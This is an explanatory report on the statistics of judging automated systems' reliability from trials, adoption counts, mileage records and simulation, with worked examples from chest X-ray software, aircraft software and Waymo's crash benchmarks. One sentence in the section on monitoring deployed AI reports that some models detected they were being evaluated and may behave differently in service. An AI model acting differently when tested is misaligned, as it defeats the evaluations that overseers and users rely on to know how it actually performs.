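# Testing records and wide adoption as grounds for confidence in an automated system

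## The question and the two kinds of evidence

Automated systems such as diagnostic software, autopilots and driverless cars commonly go into service before anyone has fully verified them. People who must decide whether to rely on such a system look for other evidence, and two kinds are especially common. One is a record of testing or operation, which gives the number of failures in a known number of runs. The other is wide adoption by other people.

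Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to buy a program that reads chest X-rays and flags possible lung cancers. It may have run the program on its own patients for six months, with a radiologist comparing the outputs with the eventual diagnoses and counting the errors. Or it may have run no trial and know only that 300 other hospitals use the program. Both facts look like reasons to buy, but the hospital would have to examine them differently. It can assess the trial by asking how many X-rays the program read and what counted as an error. To assess the program's wide use, it has to ask why the other hospitals bought it and whether any of them ever looked at how it performed.

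Both versions have real counterparts. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British tool that ran at first in "shadow mode", in which the software read real films but no clinician saw its outputs, and staff reviewed them afterwards. For adoption, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports from a survey of 2,203 hospitals that 81% used some form of AI in 2025 and 55% used it to help interpret medical images. The figures cover which tools hospitals used and where the tools came from, but not how often the tools were wrong.

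### Why the hospital cannot simply verify the program

Software engineers can sometimes settle the matter by formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. The method is getting cheaper. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models are well suited to writing such proofs, since a small proof checker will reject any invalid one and force the model to try again. That is a good argument wherever somebody can write the specification, but nobody can write one for a system that reads X-rays.

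*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) asks, "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, assumes that engineers have completely specified each component's safety requirements and can check the component against them. No one knows how to write a complete specification for recognizing a pedestrian or an early tumour, so developers instead collect labelled examples and use a training procedure to find a pattern that fits them.

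Training examples are not a full specification, because a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs and a training set covers only its own members. A good fit to the training set does not verify the system either, because the training procedure was designed to produce that fit. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), a survey of the field, also finds that formally specifying learned models is generally infeasible. It describes the usual substitute, specifying what the training data should contain, as partial. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) acknowledges the appeal of leaving requirements implicit in the data, but warns that doing so causes serious problems with rare events, which include safety incidents.

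The hospital can't test every possible input as a substitute for proof. A greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256^1,000,000 forms, a number with about 2.4 million digits. Nearly all of those images are irrelevant static, but there is no list of the ones that look like a chest, so testers have to take a sample.

*Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) points out that rare cases may not turn up within a limited period, and that people may neglect them even when they do, because they are so improbable. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, concluded that the standard statistical methods require exorbitant amounts of testing for software on which lives depend. The hospital has a similar but milder problem, since a six-month trial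 of 20,000 films will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that proofs of a program's correctness rest on strong assumptions and that correct components can still combine into a system that misbehaves. (AUC is a common score for how well a program separates patients who have a condition from those who do not, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.) Even if someone proved that a program for reading X-rays was correct, the proof would not cover the other things the program depends on, such as the scanner, the software that delivers the images, and a tired radiologist.

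So some gap will remain between the evidence and the system's actual performance at the hospital. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) calls the inference across this gap a "leap of faith", and describes safety assurance as the task of finding evidence that makes the leap as small as possible. The local trial and the system's adoption by 300 hospitals are two kinds of evidence that might do this.

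### Reliability, track records and adoption

Reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time or distance under stated conditions. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the American standards agency NIST, uses a very similar definition taken from an international standard. A claim that the program is "99% reliable" means nothing without a stated period and setting. Reliability also differs from accuracy, which NIST defines as the closeness of results to the true values, because a program that reads films accurately could still crash every week.

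A system's operating conditions are the places, inputs, users and tasks for which its makers intend it, or those in which people have observed it. These can differ, as when a developer intends a tool for all adults but has observed its use only with outpatients in one city.

Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts failures, such as miles for a car, hours for an aircraft engine, or patients or films for the hospital. The failure rate is failures divided by exposure. Suppose the trial covers 20,000 films containing 60 cancers, and the program misses 12 of them. The failure rate is 0.6 per 1,000 films, or one in five cancers. Both rates are correct, but they use different exposures. A vendor will prefer to report the rate per film because it sounds better.

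A track record is a count of successes and failures over a known amount of testing or operation. "We have had no complaints" is not a track record, because we don't know how much the system was tested or used, or whether anyone was looking for errors.

Adoption is the decision of other people or organisations to use a system, whether or not they record how it performs. Social proof is taking the fact that others do something as a reason to do it oneself. A 301st hospital relies on social proof if it chooses the system because the 300 hospitals adopted it. How good a reason that is depends on what the 300 knew when they chose and whether they chose separately.

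### Trials, operating records and adopters who measured

Track records come from trials before release and from operation afterwards. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) note in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, another NIST publication, that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Recent AI systems are also harder to test because the same input may produce different outputs on different occasions, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in service. Records of operation avoid the artificial setting, but they depend on people noticing and recording each failure while doing other work.

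The hospital's six-month trial falls between these two. Researchers call this kind of test a silent trial, which *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting that does not affect patient care. In the hospital's trial, the program reads new patients' films as they arrive.

Repeating a developer's test at each hospital can reveal failures that the original test did not. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting obstructive hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by blocked urine flow, in infants. The model's AUC had been 0.90 but fell to 0.50, no better than chance, in the silent trial. The researchers found that the patients' ages had shifted, the mix of left and right kidneys had changed, and the images came in a different format. After they dealt with these problems, the model's AUC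 was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

Trials can provide very different amounts of evidence. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that no formal guidelines for silent trials exist, and that some of the trials under review used measures with no clinical use. Even a good silent trial, by design, doesn't measure automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* credits shadow mode with removing the risk of this bias, but the risk returns when someone switches the display on.

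Adopters also differ in whether they measure how a system performs for them, and a count of adopters does not show how many do. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024, 82% of American hospitals using predictive AI (software that classifies patients or gives them a risk score) had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had evaluated all or most of them. Another 15% answered "don't know". According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the survey question concerned evaluation on data from the respondent's own hospital or health system.

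If the 300 hospitals in the example resembled the ones in that survey, about 45 of them could not say whether anyone had checked the accuracy of their models. About 213 would have checked all or most of their models, though a hospital that checked most of them may have skipped this one. The survey also recorded only whether hospitals had checked, not what they found. The 300 hospitals might therefore have 200 usable track records, or 20, or none, and the only way to find out is to ask for them.

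### Three questions about confidence

Discussions of automated systems often confuse three questions: what justifies confidence in a system, what makes people confident in it, and what protects a person from blame if it fails. This happens partly because one piece of evidence can be relevant to all three, though not necessarily equally.

Confidence in a system is justified when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, call this match calibration and describe errors in both directions. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty trusted a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. More trust is therefore not better in itself. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), who work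 on questionnaires about trust in technology, treat the answer "I trust it completely" as a possible warning sign.

What makes people confident in a system is a question for psychologists. Lee and See list a system's past performance among the sources of trust, along with an understanding of how it works and what its designers built it for. They also list reputation and gossip, which can lead people to trust things they have never dealt with themselves. (They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and one can occur without the other: an operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it.) If doctors found the program's use in 300 hospitals more persuasive than a local trial, that would be worth knowing, but it would be a fact about doctors and would not change how many cancers the program misses.

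Avoiding blame is another reason to follow what others do. *C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) studies defensive decisions, in which a manager passes over the option that seems best for the organisation and picks a second-best one as protection against the consequences of failure. In one example, a manager thinks an investment is overvalued but buys it anyway because everyone else is buying. The manager follows the other buyers to avoid blame and does not treat their purchases as evidence that the investment is good.

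In medicine the law may give this motive some support. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes negligence as deviation from the customary standard of care, which would make other doctors' habits part of the legal test. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, think the standard in both the United States and Germany has moved from custom towards what a competent physician would do in the circumstances. But in their own experiment, they asked participants judging an imaginary malpractice case whether "other reasonably careful medical practitioners" could have made the same decision. Colleagues' practice can be relevant to that question even when nobody knows how often the tool is wrong.

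A hospital director who buys a program that no one else uses, relying on a careful local trial, may have good grounds for the purchase but find it hard to explain after the program misses a cancer. The explanation may be much easier if the director can point to 300 other hospitals that use the program, whatever its failure rate.

Records and adoption are still connected, because wide use creates exposure. If each of the 300 hospitals puts 20,000 films through the program in six months, together they process 6 million films, and a fault that occurs once in 100,000 films will occur about 60 times. No single hospital could gather that much experience in a reasonable period. But the experience becomes a track record only if staff recognise the failures when they happen and someone collects the reports and counts the films.

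## What a trial without failures can show

Suppose the hospital's program reads all 20,000 films in its six-month trial without an error. The trial could still have missed a rare fault, but the hospital can calculate an upper bound on the program's failure rate. A program that failed at that rate or higher would very probably have made at least one error during the trial.

### The 3/n rule

The failure rate, r, is the rate per film or per mile, and the exposure, n, is the number of films or miles. If r stays constant and one failure does not make another more or less likely, the chance of getting through one mile without a failure is 1 - r, and the chance of getting through n miles is (1 - r)^n. When r is small, this is almost exactly exp(-rn), where exp is the exponential function.

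For a fault that affects one film in 100,000, rn is 0.2 and exp(-0.2) is 0.82. A program with that fault would finish the trial without a failure 82% of the time, so a clean record is only weak evidence that the fault is absent. For a fault that affects one film in 1,000, rn is 20 and the chance of a clean record is about two in a billion, so the hospital can safely rule that fault out.

Somewhere between these rates the tester has to draw a line, and by convention it is often the rate at which a clean trial would have a 5% chance:

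exp(-rn) = 0.05

rn = ln 20 ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/n

After n miles without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate r is below 3/n. For the hospital, the bound is 3/20,000, or about one error in 6,700 films.

The 95% means that a tester who uses this method will set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. It doesn't follow that there is a 95% chance that this particular program's error rate is below its bound, because that also depends on how plausible each rate was before the trial. If nearly every program of this type errs once in 5,000 films, a program's clean record is probably due to luck.

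### 275 million miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, which makes 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer must run them for n miles without a death, where 3/n equals that rate. Dividing 3 by 0.0000000109 gives about 275 million miles.

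A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years. Commercial fleets have since grown much larger.

The required mileage depends heavily on the type of failure and the confidence level. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough. For reported crashes, the figure is 1.6 million. At 50% confidence, a level the car industry sometimes uses for components, the requirement for deaths falls to about 64 million miles.

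A test that allows no deaths is hard to pass, even for a fleet safer than human drivers. Over 275 million miles, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would cause three deaths on average and have a 5% chance of causing none. A fleet twice as safe would cause 1.5 on average and pass only 22% of the time, so its developers would need a rule for what to do after a death.

The same reasoning gives the distance required when a fleet has had deaths. If a fleet should cause m deaths on average, the chance of one or none is exp(-m) × (1 + m). This falls to 5% when m is 4.74, so a fleet with one death must drive 4.74 divided by the human death rate per mile, or about 435 million miles. For two deaths, the chance is exp(-m) × (1 + m + m²/2), which falls to 5% when m is 6.30, so the required distance is about 578 million miles. The first death therefore adds 160 million miles to the requirement, and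 the second adds about 142 million.

### Why a small improvement takes billions of miles

So far the developer has only had to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Suppose the cars really are 20% safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, and the developer wants to show statistically that they are better. Kalra and Paddock estimate that the cars would have to drive about 5 billion miles.

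Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and these cars about 43. Counts of rare events vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the expected number, which for the cars is about 6.6. To rule out luck at 95% confidence, the gap between the two counts has to be at least 1.645 times that, or 10.8 deaths. The gap is 11, so 5 billion miles is just enough.

Even then, the developer has only a 50% chance of success, because half the time the cars will have more than their average number of deaths and the gap will be too small. Raising the chance to 80% requires more than 11 billion miles, which would take the 100 cars about 500 years to drive. If the cars were only 5% safer, they would need to drive 215 billion miles. The required distance grows roughly with the inverse square of the improvement, because the gap grows in proportion to the miles while the random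 variation in deaths grows only with their square root.

### Aircraft software

Aircraft software engineers had faced the same difficulty more than twenty years earlier, with much stricter targets. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. An airliner also has many critical systems.

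Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. One copy on a test bench would take an average of 1.1 million years to fail, and 10,000 copies running together would take 114 years to produce a failure. Showing by the 3/n rule that the failure rate is no higher than this would take three times as long.

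They also examined two possible shortcuts. One was to fix each bug as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. In one program they analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years just to find the last bug, because the frequent bugs turn up early and the rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern in a military-style command system, where testers had to run the program for 22 times its estimated average time to failure at one stage and 70 times that average later. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

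The other shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs, and developers can calculate that rate instead of testing for it. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Developers also can't establish independence by testing, because joint failures are too rare to observe. In an example from Butler and Finelli, the versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the system was more than 300 times safer than it was.

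### An even chance of another clean run

The 3/n rule bounds the failure rate, but someone about to board an aircraft may prefer to know the chance that the system will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that chance using Bayesian statistics, starting with a prior (a spread of belief over the possible failure rates) and updating it on the evidence.

They began with something close to complete ignorance, a prior that treats every failure rate r as equally plausible. Suppose the system then runs for T hours without failing. A system with rate r had a chance of exp(-rT) of doing that, so high rates lose most of their weight, and the updated belief in each rate is T × exp(-rT). The same system would survive a further t hours with probability exp(-rt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all possible rates gives

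chance of surviving a further t hours = T / (T + t)

If t equals T, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. We would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure before we could give it an even chance of lasting a billion more.

The paper itself calls this prior "rather unrealistic", and it is, because it gives as much weight to a system that fails every second as to one that fails once a century. The paper therefore also considers what an engineer with real prior beliefs would need. In one example, the engineer wants to be 50% confident that the system will last a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand. The engineer must already be 46% confident before the test, since a thousand hours without a failure raises that only to 50%.

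The prior belief then needs its own justification. A company might point out that its development method has always produced reliable software. If we assume similar ignorance about the method at the outset, n successes in n projects give a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project will succeed. Ten successes in ten projects give about 92%, which is far too low for a system that may fail only once in a billion hours. Combining a good development history with a failure-free test helps, though the authors thought the improvement would not be dramatic.

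Readers have often thought the 1993 paper set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as a failure probability of one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical, and it changes with technology.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

If prior belief matters this much, an assessor has to state it, but few people can honestly draw a complete curve of belief over every possible failure rate. A convenient curve adds assumptions that the assessor doesn't hold, and when the data contain few or no failures, those assumptions can decide the result. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a partial belief, such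 as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this figure". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion.

Their vehicle example uses the same human death rate as RAND. The developer aims for a car 100 times safer than human drivers and, before any road test, is 90% confident of having built one. That confidence might come from a simple safety monitor that can stop the car and that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. After driving n miles without a death, the developer wants to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.

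The least favourable prior puts 90% of the belief on a car exactly 100 times safer than human drivers, because this is the car least likely to produce a clean record among those that meet the goal. The other 10% goes to a car very slightly worse than human drivers, which is the unacceptable car most likely to produce a clean record by luck.

The developer starts at odds of 9 to 1 and wants to reach 19 to 1, so the clean record must be 19/9, or 2.11, times as probable from the good car as from the bad one. This likelihood ratio for n clean miles is exp((p - e)n), where p is the human death rate and e is one hundredth of p. Setting it equal to 2.11 gives 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. A developer with only 10% prior confidence starts at 1 to 9, needs a ratio of 171, and has to drive 476 million miles.

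Zhao and colleagues published those two distances, and the other Bayesian figures below follow from the same theorem.

| Starting point | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% prior confidence | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
| 50% prior confidence | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 90% prior confidence | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| Kalra and Paddock's method, no prior | 275 million | 435 million |

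A developer who starts at even odds needs almost exactly the distance that RAND calculated, while one who starts at 95% needs no miles at all. The second result is logical, but it shows how much depends on whether anyone else should accept the 95%.

The figures in the column for one death are very different because the least favourable good car changes from the one that is 100 times safer to the safest car the assessor considers possible. In this example, that car kills once in a million billion miles. A death is about 11 million times more probable from the bad car than from that one, and it takes more than a billion clean miles to make up for it. The result is sensitive to the assumed limit on safety. Some assessors may find it too pessimistic, since hardly anyone who expects a car to be 100 times safer thinks it might be 10 million times safer. They could add their doubt that the car is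 that safe to the constraints, which would shorten the distance.

Under this method, if the prior belief concerns a car 100 times safer than people, no number of failure-free miles will support a claim that it is 200 times safer. Experience from other conditions can be included, but it counts for much less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which 1,000 failure-free traffic scenarios in winter replace only about 120 in summer.

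Other assumptions can undo this caution. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allowed for the possibility that failures come in runs, and found that more failure-free evidence can then eventually reduce confidence. Poor records are another problem. For example, the log of a monitor that decides when a car should brake may give only the total number of failures, without separating needless braking from missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, showed that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously.

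### Objections to the mileage argument

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, objected that the models from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo whose estimates ran to billions of miles all used the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Using an exact method and a criterion based on "Vision Zero", the goal of no road deaths, Young concluded that the required distances in California, China and the United States as a whole were "only in the millions". In Sweden, where human drivers already have very few fatal crashes, the figure was 1.9 billion.

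The point about the bell curve is correct, but it makes little difference to RAND's 5 billion miles. With 43 deaths, the approximate upper limit is about 54 and the exact one about 55. RAND's figure of 275 million miles did not depend on the bell curve, and it is also "only in the millions". The two results differ mainly because RAND's billions are for a fleet that is 20% safer than people, while Young's criterion is for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes, whose rate only has to be demonstrably below the human one.

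A better objection is that other failures are worth counting too. Reported crashes are about 174 times as common as deaths, and a car that rarely crashed would probably not kill people often, so developers can learn a good deal from crashes long before they can measure a death rate. Even so, Kalra and Paddock found that detecting a 20% improvement in reported crashes with an 80% chance of success would take 65 million miles. Inferring deaths from crashes also needs its own evidence, because the ratio between them comes from human drivers. A car that avoided nearly all parking scrapes but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian at speed would cause many more deaths per crash.

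The model also treats deaths as separate events, though one crash can kill several people, and assumes a constant failure rate, though developers keep changing the software. Kalra and Paddock pointed out that the human rate changes too, having fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They added that fewer miles might be enough if society accepted cars that were at most slightly worse than human drivers.

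These objections change the number of miles, sometimes by a lot, but rare failures still take a long time to observe. RAND concluded that developers would need other methods as well as road testing, including simulation and tests of particular scenarios.

### Choosing the scenarios

Most miles of driving are uneventful, so a developer may create dangerous situations deliberately. In scenario-based testing, engineers specify a situation, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van, and vary the speed, distance and light. They run these cases on a test track or, more often, in simulation. An afternoon of testing can then include more near-collisions than a car would meet in years of ordinary driving.

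This is an efficient way to find faults, but it does not directly give an overall failure rate. Suppose the car fails in one of every ten tests with the child and the van. If such situations make up one in 10,000 of the situations the car will meet on the road, they add one failure per 100,000 situations. If they make up one in 100, they add one per 1,000. To get the overall rate, the tester has to multiply the failure rate in each class of scenario by that class's share of real driving and add up the results. But often nobody knows the shares.

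*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) lists four questions that testers cannot answer with current methods: when to stop testing, how much risk remains afterwards, whether testing chosen scenarios improves safety more than miles of ordinary driving do, and how far to trust a simulator. Developers often stop when their tests have covered a certain fraction of their listed scenarios, but nobody has a general way to convert that fraction into a failure rate.

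On safety, they conclude that neither scenario testing nor sampling ordinary driving is always better. Imagine 100 classes of scenario and a budget of 10,000 tests. The car has one fault, which causes a failure in 1% of the cases in a single class. A scenario tester who divides the budget evenly runs 100 tests in that class and has a 63% chance of finding the fault. If the class makes up only 0.1% of real driving, a tester who samples ordinary driving runs about 10 tests in it and has a 10% chance. If it makes up 10% of real driving, that tester runs about 1,000 tests in it and will almost certainly find the fault.

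The common fault is also 100 times as dangerous as the rare one, because it comes up 100 times as often. A study of large IBM systems found many "5,000-year bugs", faults that each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Littlewood and Strigini put them at about a third of all faults in the study, while Zhao and colleagues put them at more than 60%. A team can fix many of these faults without making the product noticeably more reliable.

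### Whether to believe the simulator

Simulation makes it easier to accumulate test miles. By 2020 Waymo, Google's former driverless-car project, had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. The simulated miles would far exceed the required 275 million if they counted in full, but Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that once computers make long tests practical, the main doubt shifts to the test equipment and to whatever decides whether each output was correct.

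The 2025 paper proposes checking a simulator by comparing the failure rate it estimates with the rate on the road. Engineers run comparable scenarios in both settings and accept the simulator if the two rates very probably differ by no more than a stated margin. In the worked example, the road tests produce 17 near misses in 500 scenarios (3.4%) and the simulator produces 45 in 2,000 (2.25%). The engineers want 95% confidence that the difference is at most two percentage points, but get only 83%. Doubling the number of simulated tests raises this to only 91%. The simulator passes only after they improve it and its rate rises to 2.9%.

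The engineers then run 50,000 scenarios in the approved simulator and find near misses in 2.83%. This estimate of the simulated rate is very precise, but they have to add the two-point margin on each side, which leaves a range of about 0.7% to 5.0% for the real road. The original 500 road tests alone would have given about 1.8% to 5.0%. The simulated runs add almost nothing in this example because the margin allowed for the simulator is larger than the uncertainty they were meant to reduce. The paper acknowledges that a useful result would need a smaller margin, more simulated data, or both.

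A smaller margin in turn requires more road data to check the simulator. Collecting enough is feasible for near misses, which occurred in a few percent of the road scenarios. Checking it directly for deaths would again take hundreds of millions of miles, and according to the paper, its calculation breaks down when failures are that rare.

### Releasing a system in stages

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that only large-scale deployment can provide enough miles to settle how safe the cars are, yet the uncertainty is too great to justify such deployment on statistical confidence alone. It proposes basing the decision to deploy on a combination of testing, sound engineering, feedback after release and a good safety culture.

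Another response is to make smaller claims. Salako and Muhammad describe "confidence bootstrapping", a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which a developer releases cars in stages. At each stage, the developer uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower bound on the chance of getting through a limited future period without a failure. Few cars are on the road while there is little evidence, and each period without a failure supports a somewhat larger release.

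For someone who starts from near ignorance, the 1993 formula gives a 95% chance that a system with 19 million miles and no failures will complete a next step of 1 million miles without one. A developer with good reasons for prior confidence could take larger steps, but would have to persuade a regulator that those reasons were good.

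## How a fleet's crash record is compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, nearly the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths. The cars have had crashes, a few of them fatal, so the question now is whether human drivers would have had more over the same miles. Researchers have to estimate the human crash rate from police records, and most disputes about Waymo's safety are about how to do that.

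### Miles and crashes

Waymo publishes its crash record online and updates it as new federal data appear. It counts only "rider-only" miles, which its cars drove without a human driver, because a person at the wheel could have prevented some crashes. The September 2026 release covers 92 million miles in Phoenix, 82 million around San Francisco, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. American rules require operators to report crashes but not mileage, and most of Waymo's competitors do not publish their mileage.

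The crash data come from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. For years these reports covered almost any physical contact. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile per hour. Human drivers rarely report such bumps to the police, so a fair comparison needs outcomes that appear in both sets of records. Waymo mainly compares crashes that injured anyone, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

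When Waymo compares its crash record with that of human drivers, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. Police databases treat human drivers the same way, but the rule favours robotaxis if they stop in bad places more often than people do. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto Highway 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), an SUV that tried to drive around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, but its comparison would exclude it because nothing touched the Waymo and because it happened on a freeway. Crash counts also leave out dangerous driving that causes no crash, such as when Waymos passed stopped school buses, which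 led to a recall.

### Building the benchmark

Waymo's benchmark rates come from a 2024 paper by Scanlon and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They used state records of police-reported crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, kept only passenger vehicles, and left out freeways.

A human benchmark can count either crashes or crashed vehicles per mile, and the two rates differ. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A fleet's crash rate is of the second kind, because it divides the number of crashes involving the fleet's own cars by the miles those cars drove. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet with the first figure therefore makes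 it look about 1.7 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as it is.

The benchmark also has to reflect where in a city the fleet drives. Suppose human drivers in a city crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times per million in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their citywide average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8. If the fleet crashes 2.8 times per million miles, its rate equals the city average but is 42% below the weighted benchmark. Waymo applies a weighting of this kind, developed by Chen and colleagues, to small areas of each city. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

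The last step corrects for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to police, so Waymo divides the recorded human injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the true figure may differ between cities. Waymo doesn't correct the airbag or serious-injury benchmarks this way, so they probably understate human crash rates slightly.

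### From two rates to 841 crashes

For crashes with any reported injury, the benchmark comes out at 3.77 per million miles and Waymo's own rate is 0.67. Over 271.3 million miles these give

expected crashes = 3.77 × 271.3 ≈ 1,023

observed crashes = 0.67 × 271.3 ≈ 182

The 182 crashes counted are 841 fewer than the 1,023 expected, which is the 82% reduction that Waymo reports. In a company post of 24 September, Waymo (2026) calls the 841 crashes "prevented", though nobody could identify them individually. The number is an estimate minus a count, so any error in the benchmark changes the difference by the same amount. Without the correction for unreported crashes, for example, the expected number falls to about 696, the difference to 514 and the reduction to 74%.

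Chance matters less, because a count of 182 has a 95% interval of about 157 to 210, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85%. The human data cover billions of miles, so they add almost nothing to this range. But the range reflects only chance variation in the number of crashes, so the real uncertainty is wider than the error bars on Waymo's charts. The benchmark itself could be wrong, and Waymo says it has no straightforward way to put an interval on the correction for unreported crashes.

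The reduction has been stable as the miles have grown. The first of Waymo's two peer-reviewed comparisons, by Kusano and colleagues, found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. Their second paper, covering 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. These collisions still show the largest reduction in the 2026 data, with 15 injury crashes against an expected 404 for human drivers. Front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction, with 88 against an expected 169, and make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

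Serious injuries are much rarer. Waymo's 95% reduction, or "55 fewer", means 3 crashes against an expected 58. With only 3 events, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. The count also depends on police reports that Waymo has to request, and Waymo marks a case as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived. Late reports would matter only if they changed the total a lot, since even 10 crashes would be an 83% reduction.

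### The Insurance Institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 1,692 federal reports about all driverless-car companies from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They reduced these to 736 by excluding incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that were hardly crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car.

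Waymo adds unreported crashes to the count for human drivers, while the IIHS researchers removed minor crashes from the count for robotaxis. The researchers read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the incident, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 of the 736 crashes, and 64 of those 159 involved Waymos with no human driver.

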